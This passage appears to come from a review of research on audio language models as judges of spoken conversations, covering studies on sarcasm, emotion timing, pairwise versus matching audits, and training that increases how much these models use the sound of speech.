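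A more direct test is to damage one source of information and see what the judge can still detect. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with sarcasm in *CLASH*. One version of each clip kept the words and timing but flattened the pitch and loudness. For Mandarin, they only reduced the pitch variation, because pitch distinguishes words. A second version kept the pitch but garbled the words, and a third combined both changes.

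The table shows how well Qwen3-Omni separated sarcastic clips from sincere ones. Each figure is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sarcastic clip a higher sarcasm score than a randomly chosen sincere one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Version of the clip | US sitcoms | Mandarin conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.775 | 0.734 |
| Words kept, pitch and loudness flattened | 0.669 | 0.688 |
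| Pitch kept, words garbled | 0.370 | 0.549 |
| Both changes | 0.343 | 0.471 |

Flattening the voice lowered performance somewhat, but garbling the words lowered it much more. Clip length partly explains the sitcom scores below 0.5, because sarcastic clips tend to be longer and the model gave long garbled clips lower sarcasm scores. After Sun and colleagues balanced the clips for length, the version with words still scored higher than the version with pitch, by 0.135 on the sitcoms and 0.148 on the Mandarin conversations.

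When sitcom clips were garbled and their pitch flattened, restoring the original pitch raised the model's sarcasm score 82.5% of the time. Yet the model labelled every garbled clip "not sarcastic", with or without the original pitch. A change in the voice can therefore shift a judge's internal score without changing its verdict. Judges don't normally receive garbled speech, so this test may understate how much the model uses pitch when the words are clear.

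### One audit item, step by step

The counterfactual audit by Miller and colleagues keeps the speech intelligible and has the judge choose between two replies, which is what a developer needs. Each item has the same words spoken in two ways, plus two replies, so a judge that ignores the voice averages 50%.

In one item, a user asks a voice assistant for a cheap seafood restaurant, and the assistant finds none. The user accepts a Chinese restaurant and then asks about hotels. The assistant suggests a guesthouse but gives a mixed answer about whether its bathrooms are clean. The user ends with "Okay, that's all I need for now."

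In the first version, the user sounds happy at first, then frazzled from the second turn on, right after the failed search for seafood. In the second, the user sounds happy until the last turn, then frazzled after the answer about the bathrooms. One reply acknowledges the user's frustration about the seafood, and the other apologizes for the unclear information about the bathrooms.

Miller and colleagues put such an item through four tests:

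1. In the pairwise test, the judge receives one version of the conversation and both replies. It should choose the seafood reply for the first version and the bathroom reply for the second, in separate questions.
2. In the matching test, the judge receives both versions and both replies, and must assign each reply to a version.
3. In the perception probe, the judge receives one version and the two possible emotions, "happy" and "frazzled". It has to label all seven of the user's turns correctly.
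4. In the response-choice probe, the judge receives the transcript with the true emotion written beside each turn, and chooses a reply.

The pairwise test is closest to normal use, since a developer has only one recording of a real conversation. The two probes help explain a wrong pairwise verdict. A judge that fails only the perception probe has probably misidentified the emotion, and one that fails only the response-choice probe can't identify the fitting reply. A judge that passes both probes but fails the pairwise test seems to have the necessary skills but not to combine them. Miller and colleagues call this a Potemkin failure.

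### One recording or two

The audit's single-turn part has 378 pairwise questions about sentences spoken in two contrasting emotions, such as anger and sadness. Its timing part has 1,000 questions like the one about the restaurant, where the answer depends on when the user became upset.

The table shows accuracy in percent. The single-turn prompt told the judges to focus only on the tone of voice, and the timing prompt told them to track where the emotion changed. People took only the pairwise tests.

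| Judge | Single-turn, pairwise | Single-turn, matching | Timing, pairwise | Timing, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.1 | 86.0 | 54.5 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.7 | 83.1 | 53.0 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.3 | 91.0 | 51.6 | 66.4 |
| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 55.9 | 49.2 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 47.1 | 54.1 | 51.1 | 48.4 |
| Independent listeners | 54.0–72.0 | – | 88.5–93.9 | – |

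A study author also took each pairwise test, scoring 100% on 25 single-turn questions and 87.5% on 40 timing questions. Neither author worked on a part of the audit they had built.

Gemini 3 Pro could usually match each reply to its recording when given both recordings, but did much worse with one at a time. Without the instruction to focus on tone, its pairwise score on single-turn items fell further, to 55.2%. It scored at chance on the timing items. Asking the judges to rate each reply separately from 1 to 10 didn't help either. The five models tested that way scored between 47.7% and 52.4%.

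A preference for the wording of one reply could produce much of the gap between matching and pairwise accuracy. Let *w*(*R*) be how much the judge likes the words of reply *R*, and let *m*(*A*, *R*) be how well it thinks *R* suits recording *A*. Given only the first recording, it compares

*w*(*R*⁰) + *m*(*A*⁰, *R*⁰) with *w*(*R*¹) + *m*(*A*⁰, *R*¹).

If it likes the wording of *R*¹ much more, it will choose *R*¹ for both recordings and be right half the time, even if it can tell the recordings apart perfectly. In the matching test, it compares two complete assignments:

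*w*(*R*⁰) + *w*(*R*¹) + *m*(*A*⁰, *R*⁰) + *m*(*A*¹, *R*¹) with *w*(*R*⁰) + *w*(*R*¹) + *m*(*A*⁰, *R*¹) + *m*(*A*¹, *R*⁰).

Both sides contain the same two *w* terms, so the preference for wording cancels out. In theory, the same judge could score 50% in the pairwise test and 100% in matching.

Miller and colleagues tried to rule out differences in the quality of the single-turn replies by having another language model rate them. They consider the replies balanced, but the median difference within a pair was one point out of 5 for both relevance and naturalness. A difference that large could outweigh a judge's weak impression of the user's tone. Counting how often a judge chose the same reply for both recordings would test this directly.

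### Hearing the emotion and acting on it

Miller and colleagues also gave each judge a transcript marked with the emotions that judge had identified, and asked it to choose a reply. This lets us track Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from one step to the next.

| Task | Single-turn | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Name the emotion from the audio | 76.5% | 88.9% of turns |
| Choose a reply from text with the true emotions | 96.6% | 70.3% |
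| Choose a reply from text with its own emotion labels | 74.3% | 61.9% |
| Choose a reply from the audio | 65.3% | 51.6% |

On single-turn items, Gemini 3 Pro nearly always chose the reply that suited a stated emotion. Its main weakness was identifying the emotion, but it also scored 9 points lower when it chose a reply directly from the audio than when it first wrote the emotion down. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.4% using its own written labels and 60.1% directly from the audio.

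This suggests a simple way for developers to better check whether a reply suits the user. They could first ask an audio model to label the user's emotion, then give that label to a text judge.

Gemini 3 Pro failed the pairwise test on 26% of the single-turn items for which it passed both probes. This figure probably overstates how often it failed to combine the two skills, because each probe has only two options and a judge can pass by luck. Suppose the model recognized the emotion in 53% of the items and guessed in the rest. It would score 76.5% on the perception probe, and nearly a third of its passes would be lucky guesses. If it guessed again on those items in the pairwise test, it would get half of them wrong, so luck alone would produce a failure rate of about 15%. The 9-point loss is a better measure, since lucky guesses about the emotion would help equally in both tests.

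GPT-4o struggled instead to identify the emotion. It chose the right single-turn reply 92.6% of the time when given the true emotion in writing, but identified the emotion from the audio only 59.0% of the time. Better prompting for the final verdict would do little to help a judge that so often misidentifies the emotion.

Even with the true emotion of every turn written out, the best judge chose the right reply on only 70.3% of the timing items. Much of the difficulty is therefore unrelated to sound, because the judge has to notice when the emotion changed, work out which event caused it and find the reply that addresses that event. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell by another 8 points when it worked from its own emotion labels, and by 10 more when it worked directly from the audio.

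Length alone does not make a conversation hard to judge. In an earlier version of the audit, where the tone of the user's last turn was enough to decide the answer, Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.6% with the whole conversation and 75.4% with only the last turn.

### How much weight the audit can bear

The human results make the timing part of the audit much more convincing than the single-turn part. On single-turn items, the seven independent listeners averaged about 62%, slightly below Gemini 3 Pro. A judge that matches ordinary listeners on these recordings may still be unreliable, but the audit can't show that it is worse than a person.

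The most likely reason for the low human scores is that the emotion was often too weak or ambiguous to recognize from one recording, but clear enough to distinguish from its opposite. The recordings cannot all sound alike, because Gemini 3 Pro matched 91% of them. Unsuitable replies are probably not the main reason either, because several models chose correctly more than 95% of the time when they had the emotion in writing. The study did not test people on the matching task, which would help to settle this.

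On the timing items, all five human listeners scored at least 87.5%, while no judge in the pairwise test exceeded 54.5%. The listeners had an advantage because they also saw a transcript. When Miller and colleagues gave transcripts to five of the models too, the best score was still only 55.9%.

But some timing items are contrived. In one, the user becomes angry right after the assistant successfully books a train for three people. The reply marked correct apologizes for "confusion" about that booking, although the conversation contains no obvious confusion. Such an item could mislead a judge that looks for a sensible cause of the anger, whereas a person who just links the change of tone to the preceding topic would get it right. This may explain some of the errors that models made even when given the true emotions in writing.

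Most of the speech was synthetic, which let the researchers change the emotion without changing the words. To check whether using synthetic speech affected the results, they repeated the single-turn tests with human recordings from CAVA, the collection that had supplied the sentences. Each model succeeded and failed in very similar patterns on both kinds of speech, with a rank correlation above 0.9.

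So synthetic speech probably didn't cause the single-turn failures. But Miller and colleagues had replaced the CAVA recordings in the main test because the actors often failed to convey a clear emotion. The check therefore doesn't show how the judges would perform on natural speech with strong, clear emotion. The timing items had no similar check.

### Information that the model has but doesn't use

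An audio model can get tone wrong in three ways. It may lose the sound before its language component receives it, misinterpret the sound, or interpret it correctly but give it too little weight. In *Represented but Ignored* (2026), Peng and Nuchged looked for these failures inside four open audio models, using pairs of recordings with the same or nearly the same words. Some pairs differed in emotion, and others in whether the speaker was asking a question or making a statement.

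They first checked whether the correct category could be read from the model's internal state shortly before it answered. They then measured how much of that information reached the answer, using

recovery = (*audio* − *transcript*) / (*labelled transcript* − *transcript*).

Each term is the model's score with that input, and the labelled transcript includes a written label for the tone. Recovery is 0 if the audio was no more useful than the transcript and 1 if it was as useful as the written label.

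The correct category was clearly readable in eight of the eleven combinations of model and test, but in seven of those eight the model still did worse with the audio than with a written label. The main exception was Phi-4, which lost much of the emotional information before it reached the language component. Peng and Nuchged could push the models towards the correct answer by editing their internal states, but the edit pushed other answers in the same direction, so it wasn't a usable fix.

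Written information in the prompt can also override the voice. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues, 2026) tested open audio models on recordings paired with text that contradicted them, such as a statement that a female speaker was male. On average, the models followed the text 78% of the time. In *DEAF* (2026), a similar test, models scored above 60% at noticing that the sound had changed, but below 20% when they had to follow the sound against conflicting text. An audio judge that is given a transcript or an emotion label along with the recording may therefore follow that text even when the recording contradicts it.

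Banerjee and colleagues then examined Qwen2-Audio, where a simple classifier could identify the speaker's gender perfectly from the model's internal state. When they blocked the influence of the false statement in the text while the model wrote a free-form answer, the model followed the text 38% of the time, down from 100%. They found no such improvement in multiple-choice answers, which limits the method's value for judging because most judges have to choose from a fixed set of verdicts.

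### Has the gap narrowed?

Newer models have not clearly scored better on the audit. Gemini 3 Pro's pairwise accuracy was 5 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on single-turn items and 3 points lower on timing items, but both differences are small compared with the margins of error. There seem to be no published audit results for later models.

A broader comparison includes Gemini 3.1 Pro. Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, tested it and 19 open models on 92 tasks from existing benchmarks. To measure what a recording contributes beyond its words, they used two differences in accuracy:

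- the original recording compared with a synthetic voice reading its transcript
- the transcript plus the recording compared with the transcript alone

The first comparison also reflects differences between natural and synthetic speech, and the second depends on how the model combines text with sound, so a gain that appears in both is better evidence than a gain in only one. The table gives accuracy in percent and the two gains in percentage points.

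| Questions about | Model | Accuracy | Gain over synthetic reading | Gain over transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole recording, such as the speaker's emotion | Average of 19 open models | 46.7 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.3 | 27.7 | 23.8 |
| Parts of the recording, such as which word is stressed | Average of 19 open models | 33.5 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4 | 26.4 | 22.6 |

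Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly gets a lot of information from the sound, so the claim that audio models merely transcribe is too strong for it. The average open model gets much less, and almost nothing on questions about stress or intonation. The comparison doesn't include earlier Gemini models, so it can't show how much of this ability is new. It also tests direct questions about a recording, and Gemini 3 Pro's audit results show that a model can answer such questions fairly well and still choose the wrong reply.

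Adding acoustic measurements to the prompt has had mixed results. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) added them to LISTEN questions, along with a neutral recording for comparison. Accuracy rose for most models and settings, especially when the models had both text and audio. But when the models rated spoken descriptions of pain, the measurements lowered the accuracy of two models by up to 5.3 points, perhaps by distracting from the words.

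Training has produced larger gains. Peng and colleagues could read the pitch difference between two segments from an early layer of Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, with 97.9% accuracy, but the model's own answers were right only 49.4% of the time. The information faded in the following layers, so they trained small add-ons for those layers on about 104,000 questions about sound. They did the same for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B.

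On questions about parts of a recording, Qwen's accuracy rose from 34.0% to 78.4%, slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemma's rose from 35.4% to 66.2%. Most of the improvement came from greater use of the recording, as measured by the comparison with a synthetic reading. The training also penalized changes to the models' answers about content. Without that penalty, Gemma's accuracy on questions about the words fell by 10.5 points, but with it, both models stayed within a point of their original accuracy.

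The gains were much less reliable on the tasks closest to judging, seven tasks on emotion and sarcasm in conversation. Many of the other test questions had the same formats as the training questions, but these seven tasks did not. Their average accuracy rose by 4.3 points for Qwen and fell by 4.1 for Gemma. Peng and colleagues did not test either model on choosing between replies, so it is unknown whether this training would make the models better judges.
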